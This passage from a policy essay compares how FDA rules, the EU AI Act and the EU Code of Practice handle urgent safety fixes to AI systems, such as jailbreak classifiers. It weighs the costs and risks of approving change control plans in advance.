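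A company that signs this chapter gives the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined that explanation. If the reason is a deliberate change by the company, such as further training that makes the model much better at biology, the company must complete a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It has a reasonable time afterwards to do this if the reason is a discovery, such as a serious incident. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months.

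This duty requires the company to assess and report, but not to wait for the AI Office to approve the change. In the Friday case, a classifier that blocks the jailbreak and keeps its older protection gives the company better reasons to call the risks acceptable, so the company could deploy it on Saturday. Removing the classifier would probably require a full assessment first. The Code's test depends on how a change affects the risk, so in practice it treats tightening and loosening differently, although it doesn't use those terms.

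### When these rules can delay a safety fix

| Rule | An urgent fix can go out at once if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | The plan describes it and it passes the planned tests | The FDA's ordinary rules on changes apply |
| FDA rules on software changes | It only strengthens security or restores the cleared specification | New application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
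| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The initial assessment planned for it, or it affects neither compliance nor purpose | New conformity assessment |
| EU Code of Practice | It doesn't seriously undermine the case that the risks are acceptable | New assessment and report before release |

The FDA's rules can cause the longest delays. A change that makes a device much safer also "significantly affects" its safety, so it may need a new application. Amending the plan generally requires one too. If good methods exist for testing the amendment, the FDA may accept a shorter application, which it aims to decide on within 30 days. Even 30 days is a long time to leave a dangerous fault in a device that doctors are using.

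The agency may not want manufacturers to use plans for safety repairs. Its 2024 draft guidance covers plans for every kind of device, not just AI. In a newsletter on that draft, the consultancy The FDA Group lists "Changes to address safety issues or recalls" alongside changes to the patient population, which normally need a fresh review. If the final guidance excludes safety repairs, a manufacturer could quickly retrain a model to make it slightly better but would have to wait to correct a dangerous error.

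US law lets manufacturers of the highest-risk devices make some changes that tighten safety, such as strengthening a warning or adding a quality check in production, before the FDA approves them. That provision doesn't cover retraining a model. A warning can reduce the harm from a known fault, but only if the doctor reads it and can work around the fault.

The EU AI Act requires a provider that finds that its high-risk system doesn't comply to correct, disable, withdraw or recall it immediately. But the correction might itself count as a substantial modification, because the definition covers any unplanned change that affects compliance and isn't limited to changes that reduce it. The forthcoming guidelines could settle this by stating that a repair that only restores compliance needs no new assessment. Until then, a cautious provider may switch the system off while it assesses the repair.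 That is safe for a program that ranks job applicants, but much less safe for one that warns nurses when a patient is getting worse.

Regulators have a good reason not to automatically approve every change that seems to make a system stricter. If the feeding-tube software started flagging half of all X-rays, it would miss fewer misplaced tubes, but radiologists would have so many urgent images to review that a patient with a tube in the lung might wait longer than before.

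### The case for and against approving in advance

Advance approval moves the reviewers' work to a time when nobody is waiting for a repair. If a reviewer spends 40 hours on a plan that later covers 20 updates, the review averages two hours per update and delays none of them. The reviewer can also ask for another test, which is hard to do while a jailbreak is spreading. In the break-even formula, the approval delay for a covered change is zero, so the plan is worthwhile even if the reviewer catches little. A named person or body has also accepted the plan's limits, and release software can enforce them.

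The FDA prefers approving plans of changes in advance to letting experienced manufacturers skip review. In October 2025 Harrison.ai asked it to exempt some radiology software, and the agency refused in April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that its reasons included the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring devices after release. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* adds that the agency suggested change control plans as a way to achieve some of the same aims. The agency also argued that holding one clearance doesn't prove that a manufacturer is good at developing such software.

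The drawback of approving a plan in advance is that one mistake in it affects every change made under it. If the reviewer of a plan for 20 updates forgets to require a test in Portuguese, all 20 go out without one. Someone who reviewed each update separately might notice the omission by the third. A plan should therefore expire, perhaps after a year or ten updates, so that a reviewer has to look at what the updates did before renewing it.

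A plan also depends on how well its results are judged. Some developers now use a language model as a judge to grade another model's medical answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) finds that the FDA's guidance on plans sets no standard for how accurate such a judge must be, and proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update a judge selects. The proposal is untested, and it would bring back some of the delay the plan was meant to remove. Checking the judge against doctors' answers when the plan is written would take less time later, but someone would have to repeat the check whenever the judge changed.

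The most serious objection is that nobody can plan for an attack they haven't imagined. Only one of Sangfor's 15 new threats had to go back to staff, which suggests that such attacks are less common than they might seem. But a threat the plan doesn't cover may be the most dangerous one, and a company that has come to rely on its plan may have nobody ready to decide how to respond.

A company can reduce this problem by approving changes based on their effects instead of the attacks that prompt them. A plan that allows retraining "against role-play jailbreaks" does not cover an attack that uses a cipher. A plan could instead let the on-call engineer restrict the system in response to any attack, for example by lowering the blocking threshold or sending all requests on a subject to a weaker model. The restriction would have to stay below a set rate of false refusals and would end after 72 hours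 unless a manager renewed it. Anthropic's promise for the most severe jailbreaks is similar, because severity triggers the response, whatever the technique.

The time limit makes someone review the restriction, but if the manager forgets to renew it and no proper fix is ready, the system automatically reopens the flaw. The software should therefore call a second person before the 72 hours run out and keep the restriction in place until somebody answers.
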